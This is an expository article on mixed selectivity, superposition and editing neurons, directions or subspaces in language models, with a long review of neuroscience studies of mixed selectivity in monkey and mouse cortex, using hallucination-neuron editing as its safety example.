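# Mixed selectivity and single-neuron editing: neurons, directions and subspaces as targets for safety interventions in language models

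## What it means to edit a neuron, a direction or a subspace

A language model predicts text by passing long lists of numbers, its activations, through a stack of layers. Researchers can alter what the model writes by changing those numbers while it runs or by changing the weights that produce them. Such an edit can target a neuron, a direction or a subspace. A neuron, the smallest of these, is a single number in one of the lists. A direction is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers, and a subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions.

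Neuroscientists have long faced a similar choice about what to study and stimulate. Many neurons in the brain respond to several unrelated variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Many units in language models do the same, possibly because models store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

When a neuron contributes to several behaviors, it is unclear whether editing it is a sensible way to change just one of them, or whether a direction or a subspace is a better target. Fabricated answers are a good test case. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict, fairly reliably, whether it is making up an answer. A developer who turned those neurons down would want the edit to reduce fabrications, leave the model's recall of true facts and its other behavior nearly untouched, and work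 on medical questions as well as trivia. However, *H-Neurons* concludes that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not give effective control. *LANCET* (2026), a method for reducing a related kind of error, is based on the observation that a neuron that helps create an error may also be necessary for correct reasoning.

A model that refuses every question never fabricates, so counting fabrications doesn't show how many correct answers an edit removes. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) therefore measures both precision, the share of given answers that are correct, and recall, the share of questions the model could answer correctly before the edit that it still answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and fabricates answers to the other 40. After one edit, it answers 70 questions and gets 57 right, for a precision of 81% and a recall of 95%. After a different edit,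 it answers 32 and gets 30 right, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 50%. The second edit leaves only 2 fabrications, compared with 13 for the first, but the model no longer answers half of the questions it originally got right.

Published results do not always show whether an edit removed facts or made the model more cautious. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) zeroed nine hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they zeroed random neurons from the same layers. Their scoring rule counts an explicit refusal as a wrong answer, so either effect could explain the drop.

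### Vectors, the residual stream and MLP layers

A model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, each vector has 2,560 entries. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

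Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feedforward layers) work on each position separately. If r is the stream at one position, a the summed output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP layer, then one layer of the model performs the update

r ← r + a + m

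After the last layer, a final matrix turns r into a score for every possible next token.

Inside the MLP layer, a matrix first expands the incoming vector x into a longer list. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry of that list separately, and the results h₁, h₂, …, hₙ are the activations of the layer's hidden units. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 of them in each of its 34 layers. Every hidden unit j has a fixed output vector wⱼ, as long as the residual stream, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of these vectors:

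m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the sum as a kind of memory lookup. The incoming weights of unit j act as a pattern detector. The better x matches the pattern, the larger hⱼ becomes and the more of wⱼ the layer adds to the stream. Most recent models use a gated variant, in which hⱼ is the product of two numbers that the layer computes from x, but the sum has the same form.

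Setting hⱼ to zero removes the vector hⱼwⱼ from the layer's output and leaves every other term unchanged. Editing an MLP neuron is therefore a direction edit, but one limited to directions fixed by training. The experimenter can choose one of the n output vectors and how much to reduce its contribution, but cannot choose a direction that lies between them.

Zeroing a unit does less than removing its direction from the stream, because other components may write along the same direction. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and an MLP layer has two units, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1. The output is (2.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first unit leaves (0.6, 0.8), which still has a component of 0.6 along w₁ from the second unit. Removing the direction w₁ would also remove that component, leaving (0, 0.8).

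The arithmetic is also this simple only at the point of the edit, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the altered stream. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* when they shifted individual coordinates of attention-head outputs in a model translating English into French. The score of the correct word did not change in proportion to the size of the shift. Some of the 16 coordinates that a linear estimate had ranked as most helpful even lowered the score.

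### The four basic edits

Most interventions on activations are versions of four operations. In the table, x is a vector in the residual stream, v is any vector of the same dimension, and c is a number that sets the strength. u is a unit vector, and U is a matrix with k orthonormal columns.

| Edit | Formula | What the stream gains or loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale a unit (α = 0 zeroes it) | hⱼ ← αhⱼ | (α − 1)hⱼwⱼ |
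| Add a vector | x ← x + cv | cv |
| Project out one direction | x ← x − (u·x)u | −(u·x)u |
| Project out a subspace | x ← x − UUᵀx | −UUᵀx |

Gao and colleagues scaled their neurons, with α from 0 to 3. The effect of scaling depends on the input, because scaling a unit changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive.

Adding a vector, usually called steering, differs in that it changes the activations by the same cv whether or not the input has anything to do with the behavior. A common way to get v is to average a model's activations over examples that show the behavior and subtract the average over examples that do not.

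Projection removes exactly as much of the direction u as the current vector x contains, which is the number u·x. A vector with no component along u is unchanged. Subtracting a steering vector is a poor substitute because it removes the same amount from every input, so it overshoots on inputs that had little of the direction and pushes them to the opposite side.

Projecting out a subspace does the same for k directions at once, and with k = 1 the last formula reduces to the one above it. The columns of U need to be perpendicular. If two directions overlap and are projected out one after the other, the second projection puts back some of the first direction.

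Zeroing a unit is also a projection, but in the space of hidden activations, where it removes the component along one coordinate axis. Zeroing k units removes the component in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their axes.

Setting a unit to zero, however, can put the model in a state that training never produced, because a unit that normally hovers around 3 may never reach 0 in ordinary use. Many experiments therefore use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. Mean ablation also works for a subspace, where the edit becomes x ← x − UUᵀ(x − μ), with μ as the average vector.

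### Editing activations and editing weights

All four operations act on activations and last only while the experimenter applies them, but each has a lasting counterpart in the weights. Multiplying a unit's activation by α has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by α once and saving the model, because (αhⱼ)wⱼ equals hⱼ(αwⱼ). Cavus and colleagues describe their intervention both ways, as scaling activations in one place and as scaling weights in another. A constant steering vector can become a bias term, a fixed vector that a layer adds on every input. In the standard design, a projection can also be built into the weights by applying it to every matrix and bias that writes to the stream.

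In practice, weight edits and activation edits differ in how much control they give over when the edit applies. A weight edit acts on every token of every prompt and is included in every copy of the model. An activation edit needs extra code alongside the model, but that code can apply the edit to some prompts and not others. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because weight edits can also be applied selectively. *TASK Memory* (2026), a system for keeping a model's stored facts up to date, combines a removable edit to MLP weights with a steering direction. For each query, it uses the model's representation of the subject to choose which weight patches to load and which direction to apply.

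### Why some coordinates are special

Whether it makes sense to edit a single coordinate depends partly on whether the architecture gives that coordinate any special status. If a network only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another, we can apply any rotation to the intermediate vector and undo it in the second matrix without changing the function the network computes. The intermediate coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and nothing distinguishes a single coordinate from a mixture of them.

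A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom, because rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating after it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term privileged basis for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. Hidden MLP activations have a privileged basis, but MLP outputs do not, because the output matrix has already mapped them into the residual stream, where components read and write through matrices that could absorb any rotation.

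Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters. They looked for the smallest set of coordinates that keeps Llama 3.1 8B's subject–verb agreement intact when all others of the same kind are mean-ablated. Sets of hidden MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, although both describe the same layer. This result comes from one grammatical task.

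A privileged basis encourages features to line up with the coordinates but does not guarantee it, and *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that they often do not. In a basis that is not privileged, we learn little from finding that a coordinate responds to many things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating the axes is enough to make every coordinate respond to several features, even when the features lie along perpendicular directions and do not interfere.

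The coordinates of the residual stream are slightly less arbitrary than the architecture suggests. Some carry values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confirmed that a model can work without such special coordinates. They rotated a trained model whose normalization step they had altered so that rotation would not affect it, and the model's error barely changed. They suspect that the main cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so favors the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

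De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual residual coordinates between a reference model and 12 others. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in all 12 pairs, so the difference is probably real, but the best rotation they could find did far better than either. As an editing target, a single residual coordinate therefore seems only marginally better than a random direction.

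### Three things that papers call a neuron

Because of this difference, Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that have just passed through an elementwise nonlinearity, and "unit" for single coordinates anywhere else. Many papers use "neuron" more loosely. In *H-Neurons* and in the work of Arora and colleagues, neurons are hidden MLP coordinates. In the work of de Varda and colleagues, they are coordinates of the residual stream. In the work of Ernst and colleagues, they are coordinates of an attention head's output, before a matrix maps it into the stream.

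The space inside an attention head has no privileged basis either. The head computes its output with one matrix and passes it on with a second, and any invertible change to the first can be undone in the second. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of when separately trained networks should end up alike, treats whole heads as identifiable but their internal coordinates as fixed only up to such changes.

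Even so, Ernst and colleagues could usually get a model to perform one of 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by shifting 1 to 64 of these coordinates, fewer than 0.1% of the total. Perhaps training gives head coordinates some meaning that the architecture does not require, as it seems to do in the residual stream. Or a good search may be able to find a few coordinates that steer the model in almost any basis. Running the same search after a random rotation inside each head would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the result concerns small sets of head coordinates tuned together, and it gives little reason to expect that zeroing one hidden MLP unit will remove one behavior.

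## What mixed selectivity is and what it is confused with

Suppose an animal hears a high or a low tone in one of two contexts, and an experimenter records a neuron in all four combinations. The neuron has pure selectivity if its average firing rate depends on only the tone or only the context, and mixed selectivity if it depends on both. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, also require the variables to be statistically independent. If the high tone usually came in the second context, a neuron tuned only to the tone would seem to track the context as well.

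With two binary variables, we can write any four average rates as

r = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

because four coefficients are enough to fit four numbers. The last coefficient equals r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0). If c₃ is zero and both c₁ and c₂ are not, the neuron has linear mixed selectivity, since its rate is a weighted sum of the effects of tone and context. If c₃ is not zero, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Statisticians call this term an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* equates nonlinear mixed selectivity with a significant interaction in an analysis of variance. For example, a neuron that fires at 5, 10, 15 and 20 spikes per second in the conditions (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) has c₃ = 20 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 0. If the last rate were 30, c₃ would be 10.

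The table shows four simple neurons.

| Neuron | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pure |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Pure |
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Linear mixed |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Nonlinear mixed |

Tye and colleagues show how one kind of circuit can produce all of these. A neuron adds up its inputs, stays silent until the total passes a threshold, and then fires in proportion to the excess. Suppose the tone (a) and the context (b) each contribute an input of 1 when present. The neuron computes a + b with a threshold of 0 and ab with a threshold of 1. If the context input is removed and the threshold is 0, it computes a. Hidden MLP units work similarly. Tye and colleagues consider mixed selectivity almost unavoidable in artificial networks whose inputs carry different signals.

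### What a linear readout can and cannot do

A linear readout adds up the neurons' activities with fixed weights and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold t. There are three ways to split the four conditions into two pairs: by tone, by context, and by whether a and b differ, which is called XOR, for "exclusive or".

Neurons a and b are enough for the first two splits, because the readout can put all its weight on one neuron and set the threshold at ½. But no choice of weights and threshold t gives XOR. The sum w₁a + w₂b would have to exceed t in conditions (1,0) and (0,1), so w₁ and w₂ would each be greater than t, and w₁ + w₂ would be greater than 2t. The sum would also have to be at most t in (0,0) and (1,1), so t could not be negative and w₁ + w₂ could not exceed t. These requirements contradict each other, because 2t is at least t when t is not negative.

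Adding the neuron a + b does not help, since any weighted sum of a, b and a + b is still a weighted sum of a and b. Adding ab does, because

XOR = a + b − 2ab

which comes to 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four conditions.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, explain the difference geometrically. Each condition is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. If all the neurons are pure or linear mixed, the four points lie on a plane, and the two conditions that should get a yes sit at opposite corners of a parallelogram. No flat cut separates them from the other two. Adding the neuron ab moves one point off the plane, so the points form a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any set of its corners from the rest. Of the 16 ways to assign yes or no to four conditions, neurons a and b support 14, all except XOR and its opposite, and adding ab gives all 16.

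Now suppose the population consists of a, b and ab, and we delete one neuron and fit new readouts to the other two.

| Deleted neuron | Tone | Context | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Lost | Readable | Lost |
| b | Readable | Lost | Lost |
| ab | Readable | Readable | Lost |

Deleting neuron a leaves the remaining neurons silent in both (0,0) and (1,0), so no readout of any kind can tell these conditions apart. Deleting ab does less damage because all four conditions still produce different activity, and a nonlinear readout could compute XOR from a and b.

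After ab is removed, a readout that keeps its old weights behaves differently from one we refit. The XOR readout a + b − 2ab becomes a + b, which fails only in (1,1). A readout that used ab alone to detect the high tone in the second context would stop working in every condition where it should respond, although refitting could replace it with a + b and a threshold of 1½.

### Why a brain might mix variables

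One argument for nonlinear mixing is that it lets simple readouts compute many different functions of the same inputs. The idea is older than the term "mixed selectivity", and Tye and colleagues trace it to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network whose middle layer mixed its inputs through random connections. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) applied it to the prefrontal cortex, where single neurons respond to mixtures of task variables.

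The advantage grows quickly with the number of conditions. Two variables with ten values each make 100 conditions. By the count in Fusi and Miller's paper, purely selective neurons can spread these conditions over at most 19 dimensions, while nonlinear mixed neurons can spread them over 100. Both figures include one dimension for a constant offset. The number of yes-or-no assignments that a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

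High dimensionality also requires the mixed neurons to differ from one another. With three binary variables a, b and c, the four possible interactions are ab, ac, bc and abc. If every mixed neuron computes ab, the other three are missing no matter how many neurons there are. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) therefore treat nonlinear mixing and diversity as separate requirements in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

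This argument assumes that later stages of the brain decode linearly, which may not be true. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the direction of the reward is the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder cannot find the direction from neurons that each respond to only one cue, but a nonlinear decoder can. The brain has mechanisms that might perform such nonlinear decoding.

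Nonlinear mixing also makes it harder for a readout to generalize across contexts. Suppose we record the population (a, b, ab) only in the second context, where its activity is (1, 1, 1) for the high tone and (0, 1, 0) for the low one. We can use the difference, (1, 0, 1), as the readout's weights, which is how researchers compute many steering vectors. The readout then gives 2 for the high tone and 0 for the low one, so the natural threshold is 1. In the first context, however, the high tone produces the activity (1, 0, 0) and scores exactly 1, so the readout can't classify it. With a and b alone, the weights would be (1, 0) in either context and the readout would transfer perfectly.

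The other main argument for mixing concerns errors. Neurons are noisy, and a decoder confuses two conditions when noise pushes the activity for one too close to the activity for the other. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared codes by the squared distance between the activity for their two most similar conditions, divided by the energy the code uses (the sum of squared firing rates). Their "pure selectivity" includes additive mixing, so they compared nonlinear mixing with everything else.

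For two binary variables, their pure code has four neurons, one for each tone and one for each context. Every condition activates two of them, for an energy of 2, and two conditions that differ in one variable are a squared distance of 2 apart. Their mixed code also has four neurons, but with one for each condition. Its squared distance is again 2, but its energy is only 1. At equal energy, the mixed code therefore keeps its closest conditions √2 times as far apart. More generally, if there are K variables and each neuron responds to one combination of values of O of them, the ratio of squared distance to energy is

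2O / K

and rises as neurons combine more variables. Johnston and colleagues found that in many cases mixed codes make orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure codes with the same number of spikes.

However, the extra reliability requires more neurons. For six variables with ten values each, the pure code needs 60 neurons, a code for pairs of variables needs 1,500, and a code for complete combinations needs a million. The likely errors also differ. In the pure code, mistakes about one variable are more likely than mistakes about two, because conditions that differ in two variables are farther apart. When each condition has its own neuron, all conditions are equally far apart, so an error can get every variable wrong.

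Some kinds of mixing can make a code less reliable. Shi and colleagues discuss a model by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which each neuron's response averages its responses to separate stimuli. This averaging made the individual stimuli harder to recover, and in their numerical comparisons it did more harm than halving the neurons' gain. Kaufman and colleagues caution that nonlinear mixing can make a code more sensitive to noise, since a modest change in firing rates may correspond to a very different condition. The advantage that Johnston and colleagues calculated therefore depends on the codes they compared and does not extend to every population of mixed neurons.

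### The choice of variables

A neuron is pure or mixed only relative to the variables the experimenter chose. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to these two variables but may be pure with respect to the value of the action, which depends on both.

The same is true of the neurons in the table. Suppose the experimenter describes each trial by a and x instead of a and b, where x is the XOR of a and b. The neuron b now equals a + x − 2ax, so it has nonlinear mixed selectivity, although its activity has not changed. This relabeling does not change the dimensionality of the population, which depends only on where the four points lie. Dimensionality is therefore usually a better basis for comparing populations than the share of neurons that count as mixed.

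A neuron with mixed selectivity can also respond to very few things. The neuron ab is active in only one of the four conditions. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the more familiar example of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to just one combination of features, such as female, blonde and an actress, and to none of them separately. Such a cell is a clear case of nonlinear mixed selectivity even though it is extremely specific.

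### Categorical and category-free populations

Whether a population is categorical is a separate question from whether its neurons are mixed. Kaufman and colleagues distinguish the two using a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition, like the table of four neurons. Comparing columns shows how far apart the conditions are and how many dimensions they span. Comparing rows shows whether the neurons fall into groups with similar response profiles. A population with such groups is categorical, and one without them is category-free. Real populations probably lie in between.

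*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (Onken, Xie and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with neurons that each encode a weighted sum c₁a + c₂b. If the ratio of c₁ to c₂ is the same in every neuron, all the neurons are mixed but they form a single category. If some neurons encode a + b and the others a − b, all the neurons are still mixed, but they form two categories. The population is category-free only if the ratio varies across neurons without forming clusters. A category-free population must therefore contain mixed neurons, because pure neurons would cluster around a alone and b alone, but a population of mixed neurons can still have categories.

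Onken and colleagues studied neurons recorded while monkeys chose between juices. These neurons are a real example of mixed selectivity with categories. A neuron that encodes the value of an offer has nonlinear mixed selectivity for quantity, probability and delay, because value combines all three.

If neurons fall into categories, that suggests but does not prove that each category has its own function. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of rats choosing between rewards in which the neurons formed clear clusters, but researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

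### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated features, such as French text and chess notation. It has mixed selectivity for those features, but many units with mixed selectivity are not polysemantic. Whether features are unrelated is a judgment about their meaning, while mixed selectivity only requires variables that can vary independently. A unit that is active only when the word "bank" appears in a text about rivers has mixed selectivity for word and topic, but most people would say it represents one thing.

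Linear mixing is also harder to tell from nonlinear mixing in a language model than in an experiment on tones and contexts. Shi and colleagues point out that in studies of population coding, every variable has a value on every trial, whereas models of superposition assume that most features are absent from most inputs. If two independent features each occur on one token in a thousand, they occur together on one in a million. An ordinary sample of text may contain no such tokens, and without them we cannot estimate c₃.

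The texts that most strongly activate a unit or direction are weak evidence about how a model organizes its features, even when they seem to share a clear meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent patterns in such texts about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

### Superposition

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and let the model store only

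h = f₁ − f₂

A nonlinear readout can recover f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h). It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. If p is 5%, this happens on 0.25% of inputs, whereas a model that used its one dimension for f₁ and always output zero for f₂ would be wrong about f₂ on 5% of inputs. A linear readout of h does much worse than the nonlinear one, explaining at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

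Superposition therefore has the opposite effect on the number of dimensions from nonlinear mixed selectivity. Two features share one dimension here, whereas the neuron ab in the earlier example spread two variables over three dimensions.

Superposition can make units polysemantic, but units can be polysemantic without it. Start with two features that each have their own unit and rotate the code by 45 degrees. The units now compute

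n₁ = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂
n₂ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

Both units respond to both features, so a researcher looking at one unit at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two features occupy two dimensions, and their directions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), are perpendicular. The sum 0.71n₁ + 0.71n₂ therefore recovers f₁ exactly, with no interference from f₂. The units have linear mixed selectivity, and the features are not in superposition.

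This explanation suits coordinates of the residual stream better than hidden MLP units. When only f₂ is present, n₂ is −0.71. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero would change that to 0, and the same weighted sum would then give 0.5 for f₁ instead of 0.

Another way hidden units can become polysemantic without superposition is what Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the network has enough units to give every feature its own, but random initialization happens to start several features on the same unit. Noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep them there. Nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or chance.

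### Units that respond to a word form

Some apparent polysemanticity may come from treating one feature as two. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a unit active for both a financial bank and a river bank may be responding to the word "bank". Such a unit would be purely selective for word form and would look mixed only because the researcher sorted its inputs by meaning.

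The test used 407 words with at least two distinct senses. It compared the hidden MLP activations at the target words in pairs of sentences, where the word was the same or different and the meaning was the same or different. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs with the same word but different meanings had more similar activations than pairs with different words but the same meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

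The effect weakens in later layers. Ait Hou and Hwa divided the gap between these two kinds of pair by the gap between pairs that share both a word and a meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the model gradually disambiguates the word.

They also searched GPT-2 for units that respond consistently and specifically to one word, without using information about the word's senses. About 67% of these units responded almost equally to both senses of the word, and only 0.1% strongly distinguished the two senses.

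Word form explains much of the overlap between the senses of ambiguous words, but it is less clear how much it explains polysemanticity overall. For units that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word form, though this figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score for word form, only 10.4% of the flagged units in GPT-2 lost the label on average across layers. They regard this as a conservative lower bound, because the correction considers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

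## How mixed neurons in the cortex are

Rigotti and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. After a delay, the monkeys took one of two memory tests, recognition or recall. Single neurons responded to mixtures of the first object, the second object and the type of test, and these mixtures differed widely from cell to cell.

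To see whether the population relied on cells tuned to one variable, they removed every cell's selectivity for that variable from the data and then tried to decode the variable anyway. They succeeded for each variable.

The tone (a) and context (b) from the earlier example show how this is possible. If one neuron computes b and another computes the XOR of a and b, each fires equally for high and low tones when averaged over the two contexts, so neither is selective for tone. Together they still identify the tone, because the first neuron indicates the context, and the XOR neuron fires only for the high tone in the first context and only for the low tone in the second. No weighted sum of the two neurons can do this, since its average would also be the same for both tones, so the decoder has to treat the two contexts differently. Interactions between variables can therefore preserve information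 about one of them, but perhaps not in a form that a simple readout can use.

Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of ways a linear readout could label the task conditions yes or no. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and collapsed when they made errors. This is a correlation between high-dimensional activity and good performance, and it doesn't show that one causes the other. A lapse in attention, for example, might both lead to an error and make the activity less varied.

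### Response profiles across the mouse cortex

The monkey experiment covered one part of the brain. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a 2024 preprint by Posani, Wang and colleagues, compared 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. It used public recordings of 13,733 neurons over 153 sessions from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience labs. *Nature* published the paper in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*.

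In the task, a visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the center. The mouse gets a drop of water for a correct turn. The stimulus appears on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks and on the right in 80% of trials in others, so the mouse can do better by keeping track of the current block.

Posani and colleagues described each trial by eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, the speed of the wheel, whisker movement and licking. They then fitted a regression that predicts the activity y of each neuron n at time t:

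yₙ(t) ≈ βₙ₁(t)x₁(t) + βₙ₂(t)x₂(t) + … + βₙ₈(t)x₈(t)

Here x₁ to x₈ are the variables, and each coefficient β is a curve showing how strongly the neuron responds to one variable at each moment of the trial. Separate curves for every neuron would give the model so many parameters that it might fit noise, so all neurons share a small set of basic curves, and each coefficient is a weighted sum of them. Adding up each coefficient over the trial gives eight numbers, the neuron's response profile.

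The model explained 16% of the variance in activity on average, which was better than predicting each neuron's average response to the condition. Some of the remaining variance may reflect movements that the analysis left out. For example, many sessions lacked data on paw movement, body motion or pupil size.

The equation also has no interaction terms, so a profile can show that a neuron responds to both side and block, but not whether it mixes them linearly or nonlinearly. A neuron that computed the XOR of side and block would have a profile close to zero, and Posani and colleagues might have discarded it in the next step, when they removed neurons that the model predicted poorly.

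They addressed this problem with a second analysis that did not use the regression. They made whisker movement, block, contrast and side binary, which gave 16 conditions, and described each neuron by its average firing rate in each. These averages keep any interactions among the four variables.

### The clustering test

Each profile is a point in an eight-dimensional space, so the neurons of a region form a cloud. If the region is categorical, the points should form clumps. Posani and colleagues looked for clumps with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups around k centers.

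K-means always returns groups, whether or not the data contain any, so the groups need a quality score. The silhouette score compares a, a neuron's average distance to the other members of its group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A neuron with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. A score near zero means the neuron lies on the border between two groups.

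A high average silhouette score does not prove that neurons form clusters. If neurons are spread evenly along a line and we split the line in the middle, the average score is about 0.6, even though there is no gap between the halves. Any elongated cloud of neurons can produce a similarly misleading score, and real clouds are elongated because some variables affect neurons more than others do.

Posani and colleagues therefore compared each region with artificial populations drawn from a single Gaussian distribution, a smooth cloud with one center. The artificial data had the same number of neurons, mean and covariance as the real data, so they were elongated in the same way but had no clusters. They then calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real neurons' score exceeded the average artificial score. They ignored any cluster that came mostly from a single recording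 session.

In the dorsal anterior cingulate area, a prefrontal region, k-means found one group of neurons that seemed to track whisker movement and another that seemed to track a combination of side and choice. The artificial control data scored just as well, so these groups are not evidence of categories.

Twenty regions had the minimum of 50 well-predicted neurons, and only three of them passed the test: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the part of the primary somatosensory area that represents the upper limb. Categories therefore appeared only in primary sensory areas, but five other parts of the primary somatosensory area failed, so primary sensory areas are not generally categorical. Clustering also decreased from sensory toward cognitive regions (a rank correlation of −0.63 with position in the cortical hierarchy), and the analysis of the 16 conditions gave nearly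 the same correlation, −0.62.

Even the three categorical regions contain neurons that respond to more than one variable. In the primary visual area, two of the five clusters mainly reflected the block and two reflected whisker movement, while the fifth combined side, contrast and choice. Posani and colleagues add that the clusters are not well separated. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (2026), the announcement of the *Nature* paper by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, described neurons in primary sensory areas as specialized and most others as generalists. That is a reasonable summary for the public, but the test measures whether neurons form groups, not whether they are mixed.

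Clusters reappeared at larger scales. Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from regions that were not clustered individually into four anatomical modules. Two modules, including the somatomotor one, were clearly clustered, with z-scores of about 7 and 5, but the prefrontal module was not. Pooling neurons from all the unclustered regions also produced clusters. Regions with stronger anatomical connections to each other also had more similar average profiles. Posani compares the result to a map of voters, which shows clear areas of agreement from a distance and a mix of opinions close up.

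Pooling shows that the test can detect clusters. But a pooled population is also larger, which makes weak clustering easier to detect, so the test may have missed weak categories in some regions because it had too few neurons. This is less likely in the prefrontal cortex, where even the pooled neurons did not cluster.

### How many distinctions a region can support

If all the neurons in a region fell into k perfect clusters, the members of each cluster would be copies of one another. The region would behave like k large neurons, and its activity could span at most k dimensions. Real clusters are looser, and Posani and colleagues derived how much the looseness helps. They measured dimensionality with the participation ratio, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. For M conditions and k randomly placed clusters, its maximum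 is

PRₘₐₓ = Mk(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where σ is the spread within clusters relative to the distance between them. With 16 conditions and four perfect clusters (σ = 0), the maximum is 64/21, or about 3. If the spread within clusters is as large as the distance between them (σ = 1), it rises to 256/33, or almost 8. Variety within a group can therefore add as much to the code as having more groups.

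The recordings fit this account fairly well. Less clustered regions had higher participation ratios, and the formula's predictions for individual regions correlated with the measured ratios at 0.72.

Posani and colleagues also measured shattering dimensionality, because the participation ratio does not measure what a linear readout can decode from the activity. Four conditions might lie almost on a line and still be arranged so that a flat cut can separate any two of them from the other two. Shattering dimensionality is the share of all ways to split the conditions into two equal halves that a linear readout can decode. In the example of tone and context, a linear readout of neurons a and b alone can decode two of the three equal splits, all but XOR, so the shattering dimensionality is ⅔. Adding the neuron ab raises it to 1.

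To estimate this number for a real region, they drew 200 random splits of the conditions. For each split, they trained a linear classifier on some trials and tested it on others, counting the split as decodable if the classifier was right at least 65% of the time. Nearly every region scored above roughly 0.9.

This result is limited because shattering dimensionality covers only the conditions that a region distinguishes. Before computing it, Posani and colleagues merged conditions that a classifier could not tell apart. Merging reduced the 16 conditions to 5 in the part of the somatosensory area that represents the nose, but left all 16 separate in the secondary motor area. Both regions can therefore have a shattering dimensionality near 1, even though the motor area distinguishes far more conditions. The number of separate conditions rose toward the cognitive end of the hierarchy, with a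 correlation of 0.74.

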